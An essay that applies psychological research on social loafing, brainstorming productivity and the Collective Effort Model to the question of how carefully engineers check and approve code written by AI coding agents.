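# Social loafing in group brainstorming as a model of how carefully people check AI output

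## Loafing in groups and the approval of AI output

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when one's work is pooled with other people's than when one works alone or alongside them. Psychologists gave it that name in the 1970s, after experiments on rope pulling and shouting. It is often suggested as one reason brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same people working separately, along with fear of judgment and a sense of responsibility that weakens as more people share it. All of this research began with people working together, but in much work now, an AI system produces something and one person has to check and approve it.

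An engineer at a software company might have to approve code changes written by an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. For each task, the agent changes perhaps four hundred lines across a dozen files, runs the tests and submits the result with a tidy description. Nothing reaches the product until the engineer approves it. She gets many of these changes in a day, and most are correct. She can read a change line by line and try to break it, or she can skim the description, see that the tests passed and approve it. If one change in twenty contains a mistake that matters, the outcome is the same either way for the other nineteen.

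Her situation is no longer unusual. Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, while engineers set the intent and own the final approval. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting strain: producing a change now takes little effort, but the attention needed to review it is as scarce as before. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Even among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all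 generated code, 61% often let the agent take at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or contacting outside services, without a close look. These figures are self-reported, come from a sample that was never meant to be representative, and don't measure how many errors got through.

If the psychology of group effort predicts how carefully this engineer checks AI output, decades of experiments are relevant to keeping her careful. But remedies for loafing may do little for her if something else explains weak checking.

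### What counts as loafing, and what counts as looking

The engineer is a reviewer, the person who must check an AI output and approve or reject it. Scrutiny is the attention and effort she gives to finding errors in it. Neither her approval nor the time she spends measures scrutiny. An output can sit open on her screen for twenty minutes while she answers messages, and an expert may see the flaw in thirty seconds. An escaped defect is an error that remains after she approves the output. Escaped defects become more common when scrutiny falls, but also when the agent makes more mistakes or hides them better, so a rise in escaped defects is only weak evidence that her scrutiny has fallen.

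People loaf when they try less hard in collective work than they do alone or in coactive work. In collective work, people's contributions combine into one product, as when two people push a car. In coactive work, people work side by side but their contributions stay separate, as when two people each wash their own car in the same street. Coactive work is the better comparison because other people are present in both coactive and collective work, so only the pooling of contributions differs.

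Free riding is narrower than social loafing. It means holding back effort because others' contributions will secure the result or because nobody can see one's own share. People can also loaf without reasoning this way, for instance because the job no longer feels like their own.

Brainstorming research compares real groups with a baseline called the nominal group, in which people work alone and the experimenter then pools their ideas and removes duplicates. If four people talking together come up with 40 ideas, and four people working alone list 80, of which 20 are repeats, the nominal group scores 60 and the real group falls short by 20. That shortfall need not come from laziness, since people in a conversation also have to wait their turn to speak. Any study of group effort has to separate low effort from other causes of poor performance, a problem psychologists first addressed in rope-pulling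 experiments.

### Separating lost effort from lost coordination

In the 1880s Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people could push or pull a load. For decades psychologists knew his results only through a short German summary from 1927. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, repeat its figures: one man pulled 63 kg on average, three men together 160 kg and eight men 248 kg, which is less than four times the solo pull. They also mistakenly describe Ringelmann as a German psychologist who never published the study. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, used the original article to correct the account. Ringelmann had only a secondary interest in comparing groups with individuals, and he attributed the shortfall to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation could play a part.

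His explanation is a serious alternative to loafing, because men who pull at slightly different moments or angles waste force even if each pulls as hard as he can. The psychologist Ivan Steiner later wrote that a group's actual output equals its potential output minus the losses from faulty process. Some of those losses come from poor coordination and some from reduced motivation, and only the second kind is loafing.

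Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated lost effort from poor coordination. They first repeated the rope pull with 102 male students in groups of up to six, using footrests to prevent slipping and a gauge to record the force. As groups grew, force per person fell steeply at first and then hardly at all. In a second study, each student stood blindfolded at the front of the rope, with the experimenters' confederates behind him. In these "pseudogroups", the confederates swayed the rope an inch or two and made sounds of exertion but did not pull. Because the student always pulled alone, bad timing could not reduce the force, so any drop was effort he had held back. The 36 students whose data the researchers kept still pulled less hard when they believed others were pulling with them.

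Levinger himself pointed out a flaw in this design. Students who were not pulling stood and watched, so smaller supposed teams had larger audiences. Perhaps the students were showing off when they pulled alone, rather than slackening in groups.

Latane and his co-authors used noise to test whether people make less effort in groups. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or with others. Sound pressure per person dropped from about 3.7 dynes per square centimetre alone to about 1.5 in groups of six. Some of that drop was not due to reduced effort, because sound waves cancel each other and voices point in different directions. In the second experiment, new participants wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, which drowned out their own voices and everyone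 else's. On some trials, one man was told that others would shout with him, while the rest were told that he would shout alone. The size of the audience stayed the same throughout.

Output per person, as a percentage of output alone:

| Task and kind of group | Two | Three | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann: pulling, real groups | 93 | 85 | – | – | 49 |
| Ingham and colleagues: rope, real groups | 91 | 82 | – | 78 | – |
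| Ingham and colleagues: rope, pseudogroups | 90 | 85 | – | 86 | – |
| Latane and colleagues: shouting and clapping, real groups | 71 | – | 51 | 40 | – |
| Latane and colleagues: shouting, real groups | 66 | – | – | 36 | – |
| Latane and colleagues: shouting, pseudogroups | 82 | – | – | 74 | – |

Subtracting one row from another roughly divides the loss between loafing and faulty coordination. Pairs of shouters lost 34 points, of which 18 also appeared in pseudogroups and so count as loafing. Groups of six lost 64 points, 26 of them from loafing. Latane and colleagues summarize this as half loafing and half faulty coordination, which fits the pairs better than the groups of six. In rope pulling, loafing explains most of the loss (15 of 18 points in groups of three, 14 of 22 in groups of six), although small differences in procedure make that comparison inexact.

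In the rope-pulling experiment, people who believed they had just one partner reduced their effort by about a tenth, and believing they had more than two reduced it no further. This matters for an engineer who works with a single model, because it suggests that one partner is enough to cause loafing, at least when that partner is human.

Latane and colleagues offer several reasons why people hold back in groups, and the one that transfers most directly to other settings concerns how rewards are shared. If a group is rewarded in proportion to its total output, and its *n* members split the reward equally because nobody can tell who did what, a member who adds one unit of effort gets back only 1/*n* of what it earned while doing all the extra work. In a group of six, that is a sixth of what the same effort would earn alone. Actual effort in the pseudogroups of six fell only to 74%, a much smaller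 drop than if the students had reduced their effort in proportion to the reward. The researchers also fitted a curve on which effort shrinks as *n* to the power −0.14, or about 9% for each doubling of the group, but it rests on only three group sizes, so its exact shape deserves little trust.

Shouting for five seconds is very different from reading code. The closest early result to reviewing comes from a 1977 experiment by Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latane, in which people evaluated poems and editorials. People who were among several unidentifiable evaluators reported less mental effort than those who were solely responsible for the evaluation. This suggests that people can loaf on judgment as well as on physical tasks, though effort was self-reported.

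### The analogy as an argument

Researchers have already applied the idea of social loafing to people working with machines. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) explores it in human-robot teams. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) adapts classic loafing questionnaires to find out whether people in a discussion shift responsibility onto an AI agent. Scores varied with the mode of collaboration for only one of the two human discussants. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindless agreement with a machine's recommendations, and they propose that a run of correct recommendations leads to it.

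That proposal shows why the word alone settles little. A run of correct answers could lull someone who feels wholly responsible and knows that the company records every miss. Pooled work would have nothing to do with it. To test whether loafing in the original sense explains weak checking, the analogy has to be explicit:

1. The reviewer and the model make one pooled product.
2. The reviewer's share in it is hard to see.
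3. The reviewer's share seems dispensable.
4. Responsibility for the product feels divided.

Therefore the reviewer's scrutiny falls.

A claim that effort falls needs a baseline. For the rope pullers, it was the same person pulling alone. Writing the code herself can't be the engineer's baseline, because that is a different task. The nearest equivalent of a pseudogroup would keep the code and its defects the same and vary only whether she thinks the agent has already checked its work or thinks hers is the only check.

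The premise about pooling requires the person's work and the model's work to merge into one result. In the rope and shouting experiments, everyone did the same thing at the same time. Here the model writes and the person inspects, so for the comparison to hold, either loafing must also occur when work is divided this way, or the pooled work must be the checking itself, with the model's own tests counting as its part.

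Visibility depends on evaluation potential, the degree to which someone can identify a person's contribution and compare it with a standard. The premise could still hold when the reviewer's name is on every approval, if nobody can tell from the approved change how closely she read it. She would also have to believe that nobody can tell.

Dispensability is the belief that the result will be the same whether or not one makes an effort. For the analogy to work, a reviewer must hold this belief because of the other contributor. She checks less carefully because she expects the model or its tests to have already handled the problem. The analogy fits poorly if she does so only because searching is tedious.

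The last premise is about diffusion of responsibility, in which a person feels less duty to act when others could also act. For the premise to hold, the engineer must either treat the model as able to share the duty or see other people behind it, such as the colleague who assigned the task or the firm that sells the agent. In practice, it is often unclear who those people are. Rahman and colleagues found that respondents were more willing to spend effort on an AI-written change when someone identifiable would own it after it entered the codebase.

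Each of the four premises describes a condition that might lower effort on its own, and each suggests a different remedy. Showing the engineer's manager how thoroughly she checks would help if the problem is that no one sees her effort, but would help much less if she thinks her checking makes no difference. All four also depend on an assumption missing from the list: that whatever weakens effort in shouting or producing ideas also weakens it in searching for errors.

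### Producing ideas and finding errors

Steiner distinguished maximizing tasks, where success depends on how much or how fast one produces, from optimizing tasks, where it depends on accuracy. Shouting is a maximizing task, and so, more or less, is brainstorming when it is scored by the number of ideas. Reviewing code is mostly an optimizing task. The correct verdict on a sound change is to approve it, and further effort can't make that verdict more correct.

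Brainstorming and review also differ in what a second person adds. A second brainstormer with different ideas adds to the group's output, but a second reviewer who finds the same bug as the first does not, and one careful reader can be enough. Loafing is also harder to detect in review. An idle brainstormer produces a short list, but a reviewer who checks a correct change closely and finds nothing submits the same approval as one who made no effort.

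If a brainstormer makes a quarter less effort, the group loses about a quarter of that person's ideas, and the loss shows within minutes. The same drop in the engineer's effort is harder to detect. If only one change in twenty has a defect, her reduced effort makes no difference on the other nineteen, and she may still catch the defect. To measure her scrutiny, an experimenter therefore has to know where the defects are, usually by planting them, and watch her review enough changes for the misses to add up.

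## Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

The advertising executive Alex Osborn made brainstorming popular with four rules: aim for as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's, and don't criticize. In 1957 he claimed that the average person who follows these rules can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim a year later. They gave the same three problems to twelve groups of four men and to 48 men who worked alone, then used random numbers to sort the 48 into twelve nominal groups. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones, roughly the reverse of what Osborn had claimed.

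Most later experimenters got the same result. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 comparisons, of which 18 favored nominal groups. The other four, which all used pairs, showed no difference. These are relevant to an engineer who works with one model, since the two also form a pair, although a fifth experiment with pairs did find a loss. Nominal groups also did better in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of a group's ideas, but that total rises with the number of ideas. Average quality showed no consistent pattern.

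Psychologists had proposed three causes for the shortfall. One was free riding. Another was evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged badly, which can make people hold back ideas. The third was production blocking, in which people lose ideas while waiting for their turn to speak. Only free riding is a form of loafing, so the value of brainstorming as a model for the engineer depends on how much of the shortfall free riding explains. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out.

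### Personal and pooled assessment

People who brainstorm alone expect the experimenter to count their own ideas, while people in a group expect the experimenter to count only the group's total. If groups produce fewer ideas because their members free ride, the difference should disappear once everyone has the same expectation.

In the first experiment, 48 boys aged 15 to 17 from a high school in Tübingen had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half sat around a table in groups of four, and half sat alone in small rooms. Under personal assessment, the experimenter told each boy that his ideas would be compared with one other person's. Under collective assessment, the experimenter said that the combined ideas of four people in a real group would be compared with the combined ideas of four people working alone.

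Average number of different ideas per four people:

| | Personal assessment | Collective assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 32.33 | 23.66 |
| Nominal groups | 84.33 | 64.66 |

Personal assessment raised output, but real groups still produced fewer ideas than nominal groups. Whether the boys worked in a group or alone explained 83.46% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment explained 7.75%. The pattern was similar for good ideas, which had a top rating for either originality or feasibility and at least the second-best rating for the other. Under personal assessment, nominal groups averaged 13.33 good ideas and real groups averaged 3.

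A typical brainstorming study compares people who work alone and expect personal assessment with groups that expect collective assessment. Here the gap between the two is about 61 ideas (84.33 against 23.66). It shrinks by about 9 ideas if the real groups expect personal assessment instead, or by about 20 if the boys working alone expect collective assessment. So free riding accounts for roughly a seventh to a third of the gap.

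The 7.75% can mislead because it is small mainly next to the very large effect of working in a group. Collective assessment still cut output by 27% in real groups and by 23% among boys working alone. The second drop is more useful for thinking about review, because the boys working alone had nobody to wait for and no other members listening. Only their belief about pooling differed, much as in the pseudogroups of the shouting experiment. Their 23% drop is close to the 26% that Latane and colleagues found when people believed they were shouting in a group of six. But each figure in the table is an average of only three groups, so the true drop could easily be much smaller or larger.

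### Fear of judgment

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation apprehension reduces the number of ideas people produce. In 1969, Collaros and Anderson told some participants that everyone else in their group had brainstormed in such groups before. These participants produced the fewest ideas and reported feeling more inhibited than people who had heard nothing about expertise. In 1980, Maginn and Harris told people working alone that three judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, but this made no significant difference.

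Diehl and Stroebe point out that free riding could explain both results. Someone who believes the rest of her group are experts may think her own ideas are dispensable, and someone working alone cannot free ride. If so, an engineer who thinks the model programs better than she does might also check its code less. But dispensability does not explain why participants felt inhibited, so fear probably played some part in the 1969 result.

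In their second experiment, Diehl and Stroebe had 36 male psychology students brainstorm alone on two topics each. Some students believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, others believed that psychology classes would watch a video of their session, and the rest had neither a mirror nor a camera. Across the four topics, students with neither averaged about 46 ideas per topic, while students in each of the other two conditions averaged about 26. The researchers had expected fear of being judged to matter mainly on controversial topics, such as reducing the number of guest workers, but output fell about as much on harmless ones, such as improving television entertainment.

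People produced more ideas when they were identifiable in the first experiment, but fewer when they had an audience in the second. Diehl and Stroebe attribute the difference to the standard people thought they had to meet. The instructions in the first experiment stressed the number of ideas, whereas the judges and classmates in the second made people worry about quality and censor themselves. Which effect is more likely for a reviewer of AI output depends on what she thinks others are judging.

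The second experiment showed that fear of judgment can reduce output, but not that it causes the shortfall in groups. If group members already fear one another's judgment, adding judges should reduce their output less than it reduces the output of people working alone. In the third experiment, 64 students brainstormed in real or nominal groups of four, with or without the threat of outside judgment, and under personal or collective assessment.

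| Average number of ideas | Collective, no judges | Collective, judges | Personal, no judges | Personal, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 34.5 | 36 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Nominal groups | 82 | 78 | 102 | 66 |

The threat of judgment reduced output only when people expected personal assessment, by 35% in nominal groups and 24% in real groups. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it was far from statistically significant, and each average comes from just two groups. Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge that their prediction assumes group members are already nearly as apprehensive as they can be. Even so, the lowest nominal result (66) was higher than the highest real one (52.5), and whether people worked in a group or alone still explained more than 70% of the variance. Something other than assessment and outside judges must have caused most of the shortfall.

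### Waiting for a turn

Ordinary conversation requires turn-taking, so in their fourth experiment Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms and imposed it on only some of them. Each student in a group of four had a microphone and a panel with four lights, one per person. When someone spoke, a sensor switched on that person's light in every room, and it went out after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some students could talk only when no other light was on, while others could ignore the lights. Sixty psychology students took part, with three groups of four in each of five conditions, and spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment in Germany.

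| Arrangement | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group around a table | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.67 |
| Separate rooms, ordinary solo session | No | No | 106.00 |

Waiting cut output by more than half. Whether students had to wait explained 96% of the variance between the five conditions, and the differences among the conditions with waiting, and among those without it, were not significant. Students who had lights but no earphones could not hear one another, so the others' talk could not distract them and they had no reason to fear the others' reactions. They still produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who could speak without waiting.

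Real groups don't seem to produce fewer ideas because they run out of time to speak. Talk filled only 73% of their session, and students in every condition rated the time as sufficient. In the first experiment, the groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes.

The design does not separate the effect of waiting from the effect of believing one is in a group, which could encourage loafing. The students who had to wait were also told they were in a group, or in a simulation of a group discussion, while those who could speak freely were told they were in an individual session. Everyone expected to be assessed personally, which should have limited free riding, but the researchers concede that the experiment cannot rule out that it contributed.

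They even suggest a motivational explanation for production blocking. A person brainstorming alone for 15 minutes may feel obliged to fill the time, and has nobody else to blame for a silence. A group member can relax and let the others talk. If this is right, part of what looks like blocking is diffusion of responsibility, and the fourth experiment might be relevant to the engineer after all.

Later research favors a different explanation, that waiting disrupts thinking. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* and *How the group affects the mind* (2006) describe a model called SIAM, short for "search for ideas in associative memory". In this model, a person recalls some knowledge relevant to the problem, uses it to produce ideas, and repeats the process. Someone thinking about unemployment might recall what she knows about apprenticeships, come up with two or three proposals, and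 move on to taxes. According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, unpredictable waits make it harder to recall knowledge, while long waits make it harder to produce ideas from it.

In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) had individuals generate ideas at computer terminals with simulated delays. In three experiments, long delays disrupted the organization of people's idea generation, and unpredictable delays made it less flexible. Because the delays were simulated, social loafing is not needed to explain the harm.

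In 1972, Bouchard had some brainstorming groups speak in a fixed order, with members saying "pass" when they had nothing to offer, and output rose. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that fixed turns discourage free riding by making each person's contribution identifiable. The result also fits SIAM, since a fixed order makes the wait to speak more predictable, which under that model should help people think.

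### How secure the finding is

Diehl and Stroebe's 1987 experiments used only two or three groups per condition, but larger samples support their main results. Miller (2009) reports a sizable advantage for nominal groups in a classroom exercise with 105 student groups from 12 classes, though this result does not address the cause of the shortfall. The thesis *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992) varied the proposed causes, using 171 psychology students in 57 groups of three, or about 14 groups in each of four conditions. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, while outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect.

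Mullen, Johnson and Salas reached a different view of the causes in a 1991 meta-analysis. They confirmed that brainstorming groups do worse than nominal groups in both quantity and quality, and called the technique's long popularity "unequivocally and substantively misguided" (quoted in Byron's article on why it remains so common). The shortfall was larger in bigger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. They thought this pattern fitted social psychological explanations well, production blocking only marginally, and economic explanations such as free riding very badly.

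Stroebe and Diehl replied that the method could not support this conclusion. Real groups in these studies always involve waiting and nominal groups never do, so blocking contributes to every comparison. Looking at what makes the shortfall larger or smaller says little about a cause that is always there. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and

 the fourth experiment, which varied waiting directly, is better evidence of how much it matters.

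Mullen and his co-authors also found that the shortfall was larger when the nominal group's members were alone than when they worked separately in one another's presence. Some of the gap may therefore come from the presence of other people, not from pooling or turn-taking. Diehl and Stroebe put their solitary participants in separate rooms, which probably made the gaps in their first and third experiments larger than if those participants had worked near one another. The separate-room conditions of the fourth experiment avoid this problem because everyone in them was alone, and waiting still cut output by more than half.

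### Redundant contributions

People can also free ride when they think their contribution will duplicate someone else's. In one of Harkins and Petty's 1982 experiments, group members wrote possible uses for an object on cards and dropped the cards into a shared container, so nobody could tell who had written what. People who believed that each member had a different object produced more ideas than people who believed that everyone had the same one. Neither visibility nor blocking can explain the difference, because everyone was equally anonymous and nobody had to wait to speak.

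Another of Harkins and Petty's experiments is closer to checking. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) reports that participants watched for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. Some thought three other people were watching the same quadrant, and others thought they were the only one watching theirs. Harkins and Petty also varied whether participants believed their responses were identifiable. Errors increased only when participants thought both that their responses were anonymous and that others were watching the same quadrant.

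If the same holds for code review, we would expect the engineer to loaf only if she thinks that nobody can see how well she checks and that something else has already checked the same code. She could plausibly think both, since an approval doesn't show how closely she read the change, and the agent's tests may look like such a check. But the people at the screen all did the same job, and none of them had to judge work that another contributor had declared finished.

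### Cheap ideas and costly checks

The engineer may have to wait for the agent to finish, but she doesn't have to wait her turn. Once the change is open, she can note a fault as soon as she sees it. Her situation therefore lacks the main cause of the brainstorming shortfall, and the finding that groups produce half as many ideas or fewer can't be used to estimate how many errors she will overlook. The usual remedies don't carry over either. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* recommends exchanging ideas in writing or by computer and alternating between solitary and group sessions. Writing removes the wait for a turn, which the engineer doesn't have in the first place.

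The smaller loss, from pooling and redundancy, is the one that might carry over to checking AI output. Diehl and Stroebe offer a reason to think it could be larger in other kinds of work, based on the economic theory of public goods, which are benefits that people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. The more effort a contribution takes, the greater the temptation to leave it to others. Suggesting ideas takes little effort, and the participants had to stay for the full 15 minutes whatever they did, so they gained almost nothing by holding back. Pulling a rope or shouting is tiring, and researchers had found sizable free-rider effects in such tasks.

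In a footnote, Diehl and Stroebe consider letting people stop whenever they run out of ideas. Anyone who carried on would then be giving up time they could spend outside the laboratory. Diehl and Stroebe expect this to increase free riding.

The engineer is in this position because she decides when to stop reading. Suppose a close reading of one change takes 40 minutes and a skim takes five. Skimming gives her 35 minutes for her own work or the next change in the queue, while a brainstormer who slacked off in Tübingen got only a rest. If people free ride more when they gain more from it, free riding should be a bigger problem in review than it was in the brainstorming experiments.

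There is little evidence for the argument, however. Diehl and Stroebe proposed it to explain a result they already had, and they never varied how much effort contributing took. Tiring tasks also don't clearly produce more loafing. Under collective assessment, the solitary boys held back about as much as the shouters did in pseudogroups of six, and more than the rope pullers. This pattern does not support the argument, but it does not refute it either, because the tasks and instructions differ too much.

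Another of Harkins and Petty's results seems to point the other way. They asked people to list uses for either a knife, which has many, or a detached doorknob, which has few. People listing uses for the knife produced fewer when their answers were anonymous and pooled with those of eight others. Anonymity made no difference on the doorknob, the harder task. The doorknob may have had so few uses that output had little room to fall, but Harkins and Petty argue against this explanation, and Shepperd finds their case compelling. He concludes that making a task easier is not a promising way to prevent loafing, because people may find it less challenging and try less hard.

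A difficult task, though, can convince people that nobody else will have the same ideas, which makes their contribution seem necessary. A long, routine change takes a lot of effort to check without giving the engineer that impression, especially if the tests have passed. A short change with a subtle security problem may be hard to check, but she could well believe that only she would catch it. Together, the two lines of research suggest that free riding should be worst on long, tedious changes that something else appears to have checked already.

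Some evidence suggests that people can loaf substantially on checking tasks. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer of its failures than people who monitored it alone. If people loaf more when a task takes more effort, then believing that someone else is checking the same work should reduce reviewers' scrutiny more when checking takes longer. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary both how long a check takes and whether reviewers believe someone else is checking the same work.

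## How much effort a further check seems worth

An engineer who can stop reading whenever she likes has to judge whether reading on is worth the time. The Collective Effort Model, which Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published in *Social Loafing* in 1993, is a general account of how people make that judgment when they work together. The paper also includes a statistical review of the experiments up to then. The model builds on expectancy-value theory, an account of motivation in which people work for an outcome to the extent that they want it and think their work will bring it about.

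### From effort to reward

Shepperd and Taylor (1999), in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, explain expectancy-value theory with the example of a student writing a term paper. To be motivated, she has to believe that hard work will make the paper better, that a better paper will get a better grade, and that the grade is worth the trouble. Her motivation is the product of these three beliefs. If she thinks the teacher grades at random, she has no reason to work for the grade, however much she wants a good one.

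In a group, the step from performance to reward becomes three steps. For the engineer and her coding agent, the whole chain looks like this:

1. **Effort to own performance.** Reading more closely must help her find defects.
2. **Own performance to group performance.** Finding them must make the approved change better, which it won't if the tests would have caught the same ones.
3. **Group performance to group outcome.** A better change must lead to a better result for the team. It may not if the code is for a prototype that nobody will use.
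4. **Group outcome to own outcome.** The team's result must affect her, for instance through a bonus or a night spent repairing a failure.

She also has to care about that last outcome more than she minds the work. Modest doubts about the links compound. If she thinks each of the three group links has an independent four-in-five chance of holding, she will expect all three to hold only about half the time. Her effort depends on what she believes about each link, and Shepperd and Taylor point out that such beliefs may match the real odds only loosely.

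People who work alone also need the first link. An engineer who has learned that she rarely finds anything in a 400-line change may stop trying, even if a colleague wrote it by hand and no other check exists. She would have lost motivation, but she wouldn't be loafing, because loafing comes from the links that working together adds.

### When people loaf more and less

Karau and Williams combined 163 comparisons from 78 studies. They measured loafing as *d*, which is how much more effort people made when working separately than when working collectively, divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.44, or 0.24 without outliers. If effort follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.44 means that the average person working separately tries harder than about 67% of people working collectively, compared with 50% if nobody loafed. For a *d* of 0.24, the figure is about 59%.

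Loafing varied a lot with the conditions. None of these studies involved people checking AI output, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation.

| Condition in the studies | *d* | What it would predict for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Others can evaluate a person's work only when people work separately | 0.59 | Scrutiny falls if working with the agent hides how well she checks |
| Others can evaluate it in both settings | 0.08 | Little loafing if someone can judge her checking itself |
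| Each contribution is unique | 0.03 | Almost no loafing if she looks for faults that nothing else checks for |
| Contributions are fully redundant | 0.44 | Loafing if she thinks the tests cover the same faults |
| Partner expected to do well | 0.33 | Loafing with an agent she trusts |
| No information about the partner | 0.45 | Loafing with an unfamiliar agent |
| Partner expected to do badly | −0.17 | Extra effort with an agent she distrusts |
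| Simple task | 0.47 | Loafing on routine changes |
| Complex task (seven comparisons) | −0.11 | No loafing on difficult changes |

Several of these rows don't apply well to the engineer, starting with the two on evaluation. In the studies behind the 0.59, pooling people's work removed an evaluation they would otherwise have faced. But nobody can easily see how closely the engineer reads code, whether an agent or a colleague wrote it. If her checking was never open to evaluation, working with an agent doesn't change that. The lack of evaluation might make her check poorly, but it would do so equally in both cases, so it wouldn't explain loafing, which is a difference between the two.

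The rows on uniqueness could imply either more or less effort from her. As with the people watching quadrants of a screen, her effort depends on whether she thinks her checking repeats a search the agent's tests have already made.

The partner rows fit worst. The same effort at shouting makes the same amount of noise whether the partner is weak or strong. In review, a weak agent leaves more defects to find, so each minute of reading finds more of them. The engineer would have reason to check a weak agent's code more carefully even if she felt no urge to make up for a poor partner. Loafing also didn't rise steadily with how well the partner was expected to do. Only the partners expected to do badly stand out, and people loafed slightly less with a partner they expected to do well than with one they knew nothing about. These studies are therefore weak support for the idea that scrutiny steadily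 declines as agents improve.

Only seven comparisons involved complex tasks. People can also do better on a hard task because they feel less watched, without trying harder. And a code change may be routine in 399 lines and very difficult in one.

### Being needed

Experiments from a decade earlier give reason to doubt that visibility almost eliminates loafing, despite the *d* of 0.08 when others can evaluate everyone's work. *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses* (Kerr and Bruun, 1983) varied how much a group needed each member by changing the rule for the group's score. The group did as well as its best member on a disjunctive task, and only as well as its worst on a conjunctive one. In a version that Shepperd describes, pairs blew air, and each person believed they were either better or worse at it than their partner.

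Able people worked harder when the group's best score counted, and less able people did when its worst score counted. Both reduced their effort when their own score was unlikely to decide the result. The first experiment, with 189 students in groups of two, four or eight, did not show the expected drop in effort as groups grew. Kerr and Bruun attributed this to a flaw in the procedure, and the drop appeared in a second experiment, with 73 students, that removed the flaw.

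Kerr and Bruun found these losses even though they could always identify what each person had done. They therefore called the losses free-rider effects and kept the term social loafing for effort that people hold back when nobody can tell who did what. Under the broader definition, both are social loafing.

Finding a defect is a disjunctive task, since one successful check is enough to catch it. An engineer who believes the agent is better than she is at spotting errors is then in the position of the less able partner, whose effort fell. But she checks after the agent has finished, so any defect she finds is one the agent missed. She is not dispensable for the one change in twenty that has a mistake in it, though she can't tell which change that is.

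Shepperd noticed that every study up to 1993 that varied how dispensable people's efforts were might also have varied what those efforts were worth. People may have held back because they saw no benefit to the group, rather than because they expected others to secure it. He proposed keeping the value of the outcome fixed and changing only the likelihood that a person's effort would lead to it.

He and Taylor later tried to do so in two experiments. In the first, 103 students listed uses for a knife, each as part of a group. The experimenter either counted each student's ideas or had students drop them into a common box. Some students heard that their group would win a prize, pizza or movie passes, if it ranked in the top 10% of 40 groups. False scores from four practice rounds made winning seem either attainable or unlikely. The second experiment, with 90 students, varied the odds of getting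 the prize. Either the best seven of ten groups would get pizza, or members of the best four of at least forty groups would enter a lottery for a single slice.

Average number of uses per student:

| | First experiment, not counted | First experiment, counted | Second experiment, not counted | Second experiment, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 20.0 | 28.4 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Prize unlikely | 21.1 | 37.9 | 16.3 | 24.2 |
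| Prize within reach | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.6 | 24.4 |

When nobody counted their ideas, students produced over 40% more if a prize was within reach than if there was none. A prize that seemed unlikely made almost no difference. Evidently, people can work hard unobserved if they think it will get them something they want.

The experiments still don't isolate dispensability. In the first, students who thought the prize was unlikely rated their effort just as necessary to the group as the other students did. They seem to have thought the group had little chance, not that others would do the work. In the second, unobserved students with poor odds also said they wanted the pizza much less (2.6 on a nine-point scale, against 6.8 with good odds), so the value of the outcome may have changed as well as the odds.

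Hopelessness could affect a reviewer too. She might skim because she thinks the agent's code is already sound, or because she thinks the codebase has so many errors that catching one more won't help. Both beliefs make further checking seem not worth the effort, but skimming is free riding only in the first case. Evidence that the agent makes more mistakes than she thought would weaken the first belief but could strengthen the second.

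### Making up for a weak partner

Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation*, tested whether people work harder collectively than alone when they expect their co-workers to perform poorly on a meaningful task, an effect called social compensation. According to Shepperd's account of their three experiments, people worked harder if they generally distrusted others, if a co-worker announced that he wouldn't try hard, or if they thought their partner lacked ability. In the third experiment, people worked harder only when they valued the group's result, and otherwise held back.

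But a lazy partner can also reduce effort. In a 1983 experiment by Kerr, which Shepperd also describes, people who pumped air with a capable partner who appeared to be free riding on them tried less hard than people working alone. Others who worked separately next to an equally lazy person kept up their effort, so the first group wasn't simply copying what it saw. Kerr called this the sucker effect, in which people would rather do less than let someone take advantage of them.

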